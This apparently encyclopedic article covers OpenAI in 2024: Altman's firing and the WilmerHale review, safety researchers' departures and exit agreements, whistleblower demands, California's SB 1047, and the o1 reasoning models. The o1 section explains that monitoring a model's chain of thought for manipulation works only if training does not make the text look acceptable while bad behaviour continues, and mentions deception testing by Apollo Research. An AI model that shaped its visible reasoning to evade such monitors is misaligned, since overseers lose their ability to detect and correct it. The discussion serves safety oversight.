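# OpenAI in 2024: safety departures, the o1 models and the for-profit plan

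## January to April: the nonprofit board, the WilmerHale review and new rules on use

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. In 2024 it returned its chief executive, Sam Altman, to its board of directors and lost most of the people who led its long-term safety work. It also released its first reasoning models (language models that write out a long chain of thought before they answer) and announced a plan to end a nonprofit's control of its business. Most of the year's disputes stemmed from that control and concerned who could overrule the company's managers and how much the people with that power knew.

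### A nonprofit in charge of a business

Altman, Elon Musk and a group of researchers founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, and Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, supplied most of the early money. Their stated mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. In 2019 the organisation added a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit, because its research cost more than donors would give. Two former directors, Toner and McCauley (2024), explain in *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board* that the subsidiary was meant to bring in capital while the nonprofit's board held the company to its original purpose.

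The subsidiary was a capped-profit company. Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of what they put in, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI set the multiple at 100 for its first investors, so someone who invested $10 million could take out at most $1 billion. If that stake eventually paid $3 billion, the nonprofit would receive the other $2 billion. The nonprofit would get nothing from a stake that paid less than its cap, so the cap made a difference only if OpenAI became extremely profitable, which is the case its founders had in mind when they talked about AGI. The campaign group Tech Oversight Project (2025) describes the caps as a way to send excess value to humanity rather than to private investors.

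Microsoft, the main investor, had put in $13 billion for a minority stake, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle*. Before the end of 2023 it had no seat on the board. A few directors with a duty to OpenAI's mission could therefore dismiss the head of one of the most valuable startups in the world without a vote from the company that had provided most of its funding.

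### The firing and the review

On 17 November 2023 four of the six members of OpenAI's board voted Altman out: the company's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo of the question-and-answer site Quora, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner and the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. The other two members were Altman himself and the company's president, Greg Brockman, who quit in protest. In a public statement, which Fan and Nguyen quote in their law-review article, the four said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Microsoft offered Altman a new research team, and most of OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to follow him there unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Sutskever signed it too, and said that he deeply regretted his part in the firing, as Fortune (2023) reported. Four days after the dismissal OpenAI agreed to take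 Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, became the board's chair, the former US treasury secretary Larry Summers joined it, and Microsoft got a non-voting observer's seat.

Taylor and Summers now had to establish what had happened. They interviewed several law firms and on 8 December chose WilmerHale, with the partners Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin in charge, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Picks WilmerHale Lawyers for Altman Firing Investigation* (2023). The client was a special committee of the board, which Taylor and Summers chaired. The lawyers went through more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews with former directors, executives, advisers to the old board and other witnesses. On 8 March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of their findings:

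- A breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman led to the events of 17 November.
- The board's public statement that day gave an accurate account of its decision and its reasons.
- The decision did not come from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or the company's statements to investors, customers or business partners.
- The directors believed that removing Altman would ease internal management problems, and did not expect it to destabilise the company.
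- They acted on a shortened timetable, gave key stakeholders no notice, made no full inquiry and gave Altman no chance to answer their concerns.
- They had broad discretion to dismiss him, but his conduct "did not mandate removal".

The new board then declared its full confidence in Altman and Brockman and gave Altman back his seat as a director.

OpenAI released only this summary, which names no incident, witness or document and does not explain why trust had broken down. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, pointed out the gap the day the summary was published. OpenAI's account describes several WilmerHale briefings to the committee but mentions no written report. Another concern is that Taylor and Summers, who commissioned the review, had joined the board as part of the settlement that brought Altman back and won him "a more favorable board", in the words of Fortune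 (2023). But the two men say that the old board itself invited them to serve, and that both Toner and McCauley gave the lawyers ample input.

OpenAI announced three new directors along with the summary: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who had run the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart. The board adopted new governance guidelines, tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors. It also created new committees, including one responsible for the mission.

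### The former directors' account

On advice, Toner had kept mostly silent during the review. On 26 May 2024 she and McCauley published their article in *The Economist*, much of it an argument for regulation. McCauley had joined the board in 2018 and Toner in 2021, both hoping that OpenAI's structure might become a model for others. They had come to think that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They also stood by Altman's dismissal. *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (Kachwala, 2024) reports that they saw his return to the board and the departure of senior safety staff as bad signs for OpenAI's experiment in self-governance. Their harshest charge, as summarised by The Decoder, was that Altman had worked against the board's oversight and fostered a "toxic culture of lying".

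Two days later Toner supplied particulars, in an interview on The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024). For years, she said, Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was going on in the company and in some cases lied outright. She gave four examples:

- The board got no advance word of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and learned of it on Twitter.
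- Altman did not tell the directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, an investment fund under the company's name, while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in the company.
- He several times gave them inaccurate information about the few formal safety processes that OpenAI had, so that they could not judge how well those processes worked.
- After Toner co-wrote a research paper that he disliked, he lied to other directors in an attempt to push her off the board.

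Toner conceded that Altman could find an innocent explanation for any one of these. She based her case on all of them together, and on what two executives told the directors in October 2023 about their own dealings with him. The executives spoke of "psychological abuse", said he was the wrong person to lead the company to AGI, and sent screenshots and other documentation. The directors discussed the matter for several weeks. Toner said they told almost nobody except their lawyers because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them as soon as he suspected their plans.

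She said the staff rebelled partly because they feared retaliation and partly because they thought the company would end unless Altman returned immediately. Many also stood to make a good deal of money from an upcoming sale of employee shares.

Toner's weakest claim is that Y Combinator, the startup investor that Altman ran before OpenAI, had fired him. Its co-founder Paul Graham denies this and says Y Combinator told Altman to choose between the two jobs, and Altman chose OpenAI. By that account, Altman did not leave entirely freely, but "fired" is too strong.

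The board answered twice. Taylor sent the podcast a statement in which he regretted that Toner "continues to revisit these issues", repeated the list of motives that WilmerHale had ruled out, and added that over 95% of employees had asked for Altman's reinstatement. Then, on 30 May, he and Summers replied in *The Economist*. They rejected the former directors' claims and wrote that in six months of almost daily contact they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues". They also said that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. That may explain why nobody thought to tell the board, but it does not contradict Toner, who said that nobody had. Their six months with Altman are also poor evidence of how he had treated the previous board, because they came right after a crisis over his candour.

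### The same question under oath

In 2026, several of the people involved gave evidence in Musk v. Altman, Musk's suit accusing OpenAI of betraying its charitable purpose. The trial took place that spring in Oakland, California.

Toner, on video, again described a "pattern of behavior" rather than a single cause, citing Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to oversight, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). She had learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little, according to the courtroom notes of Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026). McCauley told the jury of "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She also described a culture in which other people had begun to copy Altman's dishonesty, according to The Mendocino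 Voice (2026).

Most of this added little to what the two women had said in 2024, but Sutskever's evidence went further. He confirmed that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year before the vote, and that he had written a document about Altman's conduct at the board's request. In an earlier deposition he had said it was 52 pages long. The document described a "consistent pattern of lying" and a habit of setting executives against one another. He testified that such conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) adds that his stake in OpenAI was then worth about $7 billion. He had left in 2024 to found a rival company, which gave him a reason to criticize Altman, but speaking ill of the chief executive also put a lot of his own money at risk. He said he had signed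 the November 2023 letter for Altman's return to keep the company from being destroyed, not to retract his criticism.

Mira Murati may be the most useful witness, because she wanted Altman to stay. She was chief technology officer in 2023 and served briefly as chief executive after the firing. In recorded testimony she described him "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", and said that he had at times deceived her and undermined her in her job. Yet she pressed the directors to justify the firing more fully and feared that the company would collapse, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). She thought that the board's process had been neither trustworthy nor transparent. According to notes by Robertson and colleagues, she also said that the problems with Altman continued after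 his return. Murati too has since started her own AI company.

Altman testified on 12 May. DW reports that Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, asked him whether he had misled people in business. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," Altman said. Molo objected that this was not the question and asked again. "I do not think so," Altman replied. Molo then questioned him about the evidence of Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley. Altman said he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree with it, according to The Mendocino Voice.

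Jurors heard all this without the WilmerHale review to weigh against it. Musk had asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to exclude the review, arguing that it was hearsay, unduly prejudicial and a selective disclosure of privileged material, since OpenAI had published the lawyers' favourable conclusions while keeping their work confidential. She granted the request in part on 25 March 2026. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026) let witnesses say that OpenAI had consulted lawyers about the firing, but barred defence witnesses from saying that a prominent firm had carried out an independent investigation on which the company relied. OpenAI also could not bolster its case by describing the scope or nature of the work. The judge saw no basis for admitting the press release with the findings. She reasoned that such evidence would have required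 a "mini-trial on the investigation itself". She allowed questions to Toner about the *Economist* article because Toner had written it and could answer for it.

The order is a ruling on evidence, not on the quality of WilmerHale's work. But it shows the problem with publishing only conclusions, since nobody in court could have tested them without the underlying material. Shivon Zilis, a former director, complained at the trial that the firm had not told the public what really happened, though she works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him. The jury did not have to decide who was telling the truth about Altman, because it found that Musk had sued too late.

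### How far the two accounts conflict

WilmerHale and Toner disagree less than the exchange of May 2024 suggests. Both say the board fired Altman because it had stopped trusting him. WilmerHale ruled out concerns about the company's statements to investors, customers and business partners, but it did not rule out Toner's complaint, which is about statements to the board. It also found that the board's statement of 17 November, which cited a lack of candour, gave the board's reasons accurately. The review therefore supports Toner's account of what the directors believed, but the published summary contains no finding on whether they were right.

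The accounts are in tension over safety. A director who gets wrong information about safety checks has a complaint about both honesty and safety, even if she knows of no dangerous product. WilmerHale's phrase, "product safety or security", is narrow enough that it does not rule out such a safety complaint. Taylor and Summers went further than the summary supports when they wrote in *The Economist* that the review had rejected the idea that any kind of AI safety concern made Altman's replacement necessary.

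Toner and the new directors disagree about what the board should have done with its distrust. According to the summary of the WilmerHale review, Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", but the directors were free either to keep him or to dismiss him. Toner argues that a board charged with independent oversight cannot work with a chief executive whose word it doubts when he is its "main conduit to the company". The new directors decided, after seeing the lawyers' findings, that they could work with him.

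The old board's procedure looks poor. The directors prepared more than the public knew in 2023, with several weeks of discussion, a bundle of screenshots and 52 pages from Sutskever, but all of this came from one side, and Altman never got to answer it. Fear of his reaction explains their secrecy before the vote, but not why they told staff and investors so little afterwards, when they needed support from people like Murati, who shared many of their complaints. Altman denies that he lied to the board, but four former colleagues, two of whom had backed his return, have now testified under oath that he was deceptive in some way. Their testimony makes it considerably harder to attribute Toner's account to a grudge.

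### New rules on use

In January 2024, while WilmerHale's review was still under way, OpenAI rewrote its usage policies and dropped a blanket ban on "military and warfare" uses. Customers still could not use its services to develop weapons or to harm people. The company said it wanted to allow national-security work that fitted its mission, such as a cybersecurity project with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In December it went further and announced a partnership with Anduril, a maker of autonomous weapons and surveillance systems, to improve defences that detect and stop drones attacking US forces. OpenAI presented the work as defensive, but it put the company's models into a system for use in combat, which the policy of a year earlier would have ruled out.

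With elections due in many countries, OpenAI also announced in January that it would not allow people to use its tools to build applications for political campaigning or lobbying, or chatbots that pose as real candidates. It said its image generator, DALL-E, would refuse requests for pictures of real people. At the end of May it reported that over three months it had disrupted five covert influence operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel that had used its models to write and translate posts and comments. None rated higher than 2 on the six-step Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. That suggests a small reach, but OpenAI did the rating itself and could rate only the operations it had caught.

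In February the company previewed Sora, a model that generates videos up to a minute long from written descriptions. The obvious worry was that people would use it to make convincing fake footage in an election year. OpenAI held back a general release and gave access to a few artists and film-makers, and to red teamers, who try to make a system produce harmful output and here focused on misinformation, hateful content and bias. In December, after the US election, OpenAI released a faster version to paying ChatGPT subscribers. Its videos carried a visible watermark by default and metadata recording their origin. OpenAI blocked sexual deepfakes and at first let only a limited group of users upload images of real people.

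## May to August: safety researchers leave and employees ask for outside checks

On Monday 13 May 2024 OpenAI presented GPT-4o, a model that takes in text, sound and images and can hold a spoken conversation. By the end of that week both leaders of OpenAI's long-term safety research had resigned, the company had disbanded their team, and a reporter had revealed the contracts that kept former employees quiet.

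The Washington Post reported in July that OpenAI had squeezed GPT-4o's tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a launch date its leaders had set. One employee complained that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Nothing suggests that GPT-4o could have caused a catastrophe, but OpenAI meant to use the same procedures on much more capable models.

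The other dispute was about a voice called Sky, which many listeners took for Scarlett Johansson, who had played an AI companion in *Her*. Johansson said that Altman had asked to use her voice in September 2023, that she had refused, and that he had asked again just before the launch. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) reports the company's position that it had trained the voice on another actress and "never intended" a resemblance. Altman, however, had posted the single word "her" about the launch. OpenAI withdrew the voice, and Altman apologised to Johansson.

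### Sutskever and Leike resign

Sutskever announced his exit on 14 May. He had not returned to work since the November crisis, although he was still formally chief scientist and co-leader of the Superalignment team, which OpenAI had formed in July 2023 to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. In a warm farewell, he said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI. Altman responded warmly in a message that OpenAI (2024) published, and named the research director Jakub Pachocki as the new chief scientist. In June Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The company said it would release no product before a safe superintelligence, and by September it had raised $1 billion.

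Jan Leike, the team's other leader, left on the same day with a two-word post, "I resigned", according to Fortune (2024). That Friday, he explained that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities and thought it should put far more effort into preparing for its next models, including their security, monitoring and effects on society. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes him as saying that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also said his team had at times struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company.

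In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, the law professor Salib (2024) treated the resignations as evidence that the company had abandoned its support for safety work. Salib reasoned that people who feared AI would not otherwise give up a job at OpenAI, which had the best models to study and plenty of money. Salib also argued that they had not left because their specialty was obsolete, since both men could easily have moved to work on making models more capable. The argument has force, but it assumes that they had nowhere comparable to go. Within two weeks Leike had joined Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, to continue the same research. His move shows that he preferred Anthropic's terms, a weaker conclusion than Salib's.

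### What Superalignment found

Developers align chatbots largely by having people judge their answers, but this method fails once a model does work that people cannot evaluate. The team gave itself four years to find a replacement. It planned to build an automated researcher about as good as a human one, then run it at a very large scale to solve the rest of the problem.

The Superalignment team's first major paper, in December 2023, tested whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The researchers had a model of roughly GPT-2's ability label examples, then trained the much stronger GPT-4 on those labels, including the mistakes. GPT-4 did better than the weaker model, and when they also trained it to favor its own confident answers over the weaker model's, it performed on language tasks at a level between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. A weak supervisor could therefore bring out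 much, but not all, of a strong model's ability. The method did considerably worse at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, a task closer to how OpenAI trains ChatGPT.

Another result came out in June 2024, after the team had gone. It used sparse autoencoders, networks that reconstruct a model's internal activity from only a few active features at a time. The hope is that each feature matches a concept a person can recognise. The researchers found 16 million features in GPT-4. Some were easy to interpret, such as one that responded to phrases about human imperfection, but many were not. When the researchers fed the reconstructed activity back into GPT-4, it performed like a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power, so the features missed much of what GPT-4 had learned.

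### The promise of 20%

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced the team, had promised "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years". Compute means computing power, in practice time on specialised chips. OpenAI pledged it to the problem of aligning superintelligence and expected many teams to contribute, so it did not strictly promise all of it to the Superalignment team.

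*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team who said it never got close to that share. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and teams could ask for extra in between. The sources said senior managers, including Murati, routinely refused Superalignment's requests. Five of them said the problem worsened after the board fired Altman, when Sutskever's absence left the team without anyone influential enough to argue for its share, but one said the problem had been there from the start. If that source is right, the November crisis cannot explain the shortage, because OpenAI was already falling short of its pledge while Sutskever still sat on the board.

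The shortfall is hard to calculate because nobody told the team how to count the 20%. Suppose OpenAI held 100 units of compute in July 2023. The team's 20% would then be 20 units, or 5 a year if OpenAI spread them evenly over four years. If OpenAI's total compute doubled every year, those 5 units would be 5% of the total in the first year, 2.5% in the second and about 0.6% in the fourth. A more generous reading would give the team 20 units every year, but its share would still fall from 20% to 2.5% by the fourth year. The promise could also be read as letting OpenAI leave most of the 20 units until the last year, in which case OpenAI had not broken it by May 2024.

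*Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI* (Farrow and Marantz, 2026) later put the team's actual share at 1 to 2% of the company's compute, often on its oldest hardware. Even at 2%, the team would have received 5 units, the minimum under an even schedule, only if OpenAI's total had already grown from 100 units to 250. The team may therefore have received less than that minimum. OpenAI might have provided more compute later, but that is a weak defence because it closed the team in the first year.

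Altman and Brockman answered Leike in a joint post. They thanked him, agreed that safety work had to keep pace with each new model, and emphasized rigorous testing and learning from real systems. They did not explain what had happened to the 20%, and Kahn got no reply from the company.

On 1 August Altman restated the pledge as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts across the entire company, and said OpenAI had promised this the previous July. The 2023 pledge had in fact covered only Superalignment's work, which the announcement described as additional to existing work on the safety of products like ChatGPT. Altman's version let OpenAI count both, which made the target much easier to reach without any more research on superintelligence.

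### How the exit agreements worked

Few former employees had talked about any of this. On 17 May Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, explained why, and five days later a follow-up in Vox published the documents. The arrangement worked in stages:

1. Employees earned much of their pay as equity, a financial stake in the company. Once a stake had vested, they assumed that it was theirs for good.
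2. The founding documents of the company that held this equity said otherwise. A leaver had 60 days to sign a "general release", or the vested stake would vanish.
3. The release was more than the usual waiver of legal claims. It included a promise never to criticise OpenAI, with no end date, and a secrecy clause that forbade the signer even to mention the agreement.
4. In two cases that Vox reviewed, OpenAI gave people seven days to sign. When they asked for more time, it warned them that refusal could affect their equity.
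5. When one man hired a lawyer and still refused, OpenAI changed the threat. He could keep his stake but could not take part in future tender offers, the occasional sales that OpenAI arranged for staff.

OpenAI was a private company, so equity that its owner could not sell in a tender offer was worth little in practice. The second threat therefore put similar pressure on departing employees, and the company could still truthfully say that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

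On 18 May, Altman apologised for the provision, called himself "genuinely embarrassed", and wrote that he had not known about it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. But Kwon had signed a separation letter that stated the 60-day rule in plain language, and the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, had signed the nondisparagement agreement. Altman's signature was on the founding documents of April 2023, which also gave the company sole discretion over who could sell. This means he had access to the information a year before he apologised, though it does not prove that he lied, because chief executives do sign papers they have not read closely. OpenAI did not directly answer when Vox asked how the clauses had got into the documents without his knowledge.

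On 23 May the company wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that OpenAI also released most of them from their promise not to criticise it. The exception was people with mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to disparage them. A spokesperson said that former staff had always been able to sell in tender offers at the same price "regardless of where they work", but this left unclear whether someone who refused to sign could sell at all.

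### Kokotajlo, Saunders and Aschenbrenner

Much of this came to light because Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. He had joined the company's governance team in 2022 and quit in April 2024, having "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership". He expected to lose a stake that made up about 85% of his family's net worth, according to the newsletter post *OpenAI: Exodus* by thezvi. OpenAI's promise of 23 May meant that he would keep it, but he had not known that when he refused.

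In August Kokotajlo estimated that only about 16 of some 30 people working on AGI safety remained. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that those who left had given up one by one as the company turned towards products, and described a "chilling effect" on research into the risks of AGI. Kokotajlo was a critic who had left four months earlier, and he admitted that he could not speak for everyone's motives. However, Goldman names eight people who left besides Sutskever and Leike, and OpenAI's reply did not dispute the figures. Some prominent researchers would have been less concerned about the departures. Yann LeCun of Meta, for instance, thought that the whole field exaggerated the danger.

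William Saunders, who had worked on Superalignment, resigned in February. When asked why at the time, he said "no comment". Once free to talk, he said he had feared he was working for the Titanic of AI, a company that put new products ahead of safety. In September he told a Senate subcommittee that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's internal security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass its controls and steal its most advanced models. This claim was more specific than most of the former employees' complaints, and the risk it described does not depend on any theory about superintelligence.

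Leopold Aschenbrenner, also of Superalignment, raised a similar worry while he worked at OpenAI. The company fired him and his colleague Pavel Izmailov in April for allegedly leaking information. According to his account, summarised in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, he had written a memo on the company's poor security and shared it with the board after a serious incident. He said OpenAI reprimanded him for this and later looked for a reason to dismiss him. By his account, the alleged leak was a safety planning document that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment, after removing what he considered sensitive. He said the company told him outright that it would not have fired him without the memo. He had also declined to sign the staff letter for Altman's return.

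OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal. It also rejected his description of its security, and said that before he joined, it had dealt with a 2023 breach of its internal messaging system by a hacker and informed the board. Both sides agree that he raised concerns and shared a document outside the company, but they disagree about which of these led to his dismissal, and neither has published enough evidence to settle the question.

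### A right to warn

On 4 June, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven came from OpenAI, among them Kokotajlo, Saunders and four current employees who stayed anonymous. They argued that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report something illegal, whereas many of the risks that worried them broke no law. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

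- A company will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested equity.
- It will give staff an anonymous way to take such concerns to the board, to regulators and to a qualified independent organisation.
- It will let current and former staff raise such concerns in public, provided they protect trade secrets.
- It will not retaliate against people who disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

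Kokotajlo accused OpenAI of "recklessly racing" to build AGI first, in an interview quoted in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. The letter described no dangerous incident, so outsiders could not easily assess its warning. Its demand does not depend on such an incident, though, since people bound to secrecy can hardly be expected to publish their evidence first. The fourth principle is the hardest for a company to accept, because it would let an employee decide that the internal channels had failed and then release information that might help competitors or make an attack easier. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that debate was crucial, and already had an anonymous hotline.

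In July, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about the contracts. They alleged that OpenAI had made staff give up their right to whistleblower rewards and get the company's consent before disclosing information to federal authorities. SEC rules forbid companies from impeding reports of possible securities violations. The charge was narrower than the open letter's but more dangerous for OpenAI, because the SEC could investigate it without taking a view on AGI. OpenAI said that its whistleblower policy protected such disclosures and that it had already removed the nondisparagement terms.

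Five senators, led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii, wrote to Altman on 22 July. They asked whether OpenAI would honour the 20% compute pledge, stop enforcing nondisparagement agreements and let government agencies test its next major model before release. Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa separately asked to see the contracts. Kwon, in a reply to the senators, and Altman, in a post on 1 August, repeated that the old nondisparagement terms were void and offered the broader version of the compute pledge. Altman also promised the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, early access to the next model. OpenAI and the institute signed an agreement at the end of August that allowed the institute to examine a model but gave it no power to stop the release.

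### Who oversaw safety now

OpenAI responded to the resignations on 28 May by announcing a Safety and Security Committee of the board. Its members, Taylor, D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman, had 90 days to review the company's safeguards and could only make recommendations to the full board. Altman's seat was the obvious flaw, because he would be reviewing decisions he was responsible for as chief executive.

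Altman left the Safety and Security Committee on 16 September. Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University who had joined OpenAI's board in August, became its chair. D'Angelo and Seligman stayed, and Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the National Security Agency, joined them. The committee could now delay a model's release until OpenAI had dealt with the committee's safety concerns. It was now independent of OpenAI's managers, but all four members were still OpenAI directors and relied on the company's staff for information. The old board also had formal power over Altman, and its former members complained that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

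Day-to-day safety work was by then spread across several groups. Alignment researchers joined the main research division under the co-founder John Schulman, until he too left in August. Safety Systems handled models already in use, and Preparedness tested new ones for dangerous capabilities. In July OpenAI moved the head of Preparedness, Aleksander Madry, to a research job on reasoning. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes saw a case for no longer keeping safety researchers "cloistered", while granting that critics had good reason for doubt. Researchers who work beside the people building a model can influence it earlier. But they also compete with product work for compute and the same managers' attention, and Superalignment had already lost that competition despite being a named team with two senior leaders and a public pledge behind it.

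### OpenAI and California's safety bills

SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have made outside checks a legal requirement. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued over catastrophic harm, and the bill would have protected employees who reported dangers.

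OpenAI came out against the bill on 21 August. In a letter to Wiener, Kwon argued that it would slow innovation and drive engineers and companies out of California. He wrote that the federal government should regulate the most serious risks, partly because they affect national security, and that a patchwork of state laws would get in the way. Wiener replied that Kwon had not criticised any provision of the bill. He said that the bill applied to any company doing business in California, so developers could not avoid it by leaving, and that Congress had shown no sign of acting. He added that the bill mostly required what the large laboratories had already promised to do.

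Kokotajlo and Saunders also wrote to Wiener, saying that OpenAI's complaints "do not seem in good faith" given how often Altman had called for regulation. Kokotajlo told Goldman that the company had betrayed a 2022 plan to make voluntary commitments a template for law. Kwon could support federal rules and oppose state ones without hypocrisy, but because no federal bill was close to passing, the practical effect of his position was to leave OpenAI's commitments voluntary.

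The legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it regulated models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security.

A year later Newsom signed a lighter bill by Wiener, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report on new models before or when they release them, and notify the state of critical safety incidents. It has no audit or shutdown requirement and caps fines at $1 million per violation. But it bars developers from silencing or punishing employees responsible for managing serious risks when they report a catastrophic danger, and it requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel for such reports. These provisions wrote into law part of what the 13 signatories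 had asked for, though they do not give employees a general right to disclose confidential information publicly.

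## September to December: the o1 reasoning models and how their safety was tested

OpenAI released o1-preview and the smaller, faster o1-mini on 12 September 2024, four months after closing its Superalignment team. The full o1 followed on 5 December. These were the company's first reasoning models. Testers could now search their written reasoning for signs of deception, and OpenAI could now train them to go through its safety rules before answering.

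### How o1 differs from a chat model

GPT-4o starts its answer as soon as it has processed the question. By 2022 researchers had found that adding "think step by step" to a prompt made chat models better at hard problems. *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, by the software developer Willison, describes o1 as a specialised extension of that technique.

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason before answering. In outline, the model attempts a problem many times, a grading procedure scores the attempts, and training makes the reasoning behind the high-scoring ones more likely. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 learned to break hard steps into simpler ones, correct its mistakes and try another approach when the first one failed. The company did not publish the algorithm or explain how it scored the attempts.

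Accuracy rose with the computing power used in this training and with test-time compute, the computing power used while the model answers. OpenAI's charts plot compute on a logarithmic scale, so each further gain in accuracy required multiplying the compute. OpenAI could still get better answers from a finished model by letting it work for longer.

The company's main example was the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for the best American high-school students. It has 15 questions, each with a whole number as its answer, so it is easy to run a model 64 times and take the most common answer. An appendix to OpenAI's article gives these scores:

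| Model | One attempt | Vote over 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% |

(The main text puts GPT-4o at 12%, without explaining the difference.) When OpenAI drew 1,000 answers from o1 for each question and had a learned scoring function choose among them, the score rose to 93%, or 13.9 questions out of 15, which was above the cutoff for the USA Mathematical Olympiad. Voting helped GPT-4o much less than the o1 models, because a vote works only if the model reaches the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. The table also shows a gap between o1, the source of OpenAI's headline figures in September, and o1-preview, the model its customers got.

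A version of o1 with extra training in programming scored much higher when it was allowed more attempts. Under the rules of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allow 50 submissions per problem, it scored 213 points and ranked around the middle of the human contestants. With 10,000 submissions it scored 362, enough for a gold medal. Programming contests suit this approach because a computer can test each submission. On some ordinary writing tasks, where no such test exists, human judges did not prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o.

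### Why OpenAI hid the reasoning

ChatGPT showed users a summary of o1's chain of thought and hid the original. OpenAI argued that the raw text could let it monitor a model for signs of manipulation, but only if the model wrote freely. Training the chain of thought to look acceptable might change the text without changing the bad behaviour. OpenAI therefore said it could not train the chain of thought to comply with its policies, and it did not want users to see the unfiltered result. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage, presumably because rivals could have trained their own models on the text.

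Developers objected that they were paying for reasoning they could not read, which made it harder to find out why an answer was wrong. OpenAI warned some users who tried to extract the hidden text that they could lose access to the model.

The safety argument is a good reason not to train the chain of thought but a weaker reason to hide it, and it does not explain why outside testers could not see it. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, examined o1 before its release without access to the raw reasoning, as OpenAI (2024) acknowledged in the December system card. Apollo had to ask the model for short summaries instead, which may not have matched the raw reasoning.

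### The system cards and their ratings

OpenAI published a system card with each release, rating the models under its Preparedness Framework. The framework then covered four areas of catastrophic risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. Each model received a rating of low, medium, high or critical in each area. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its rating was medium or below with safeguards in place, and could develop it further only if its rating was high or below.

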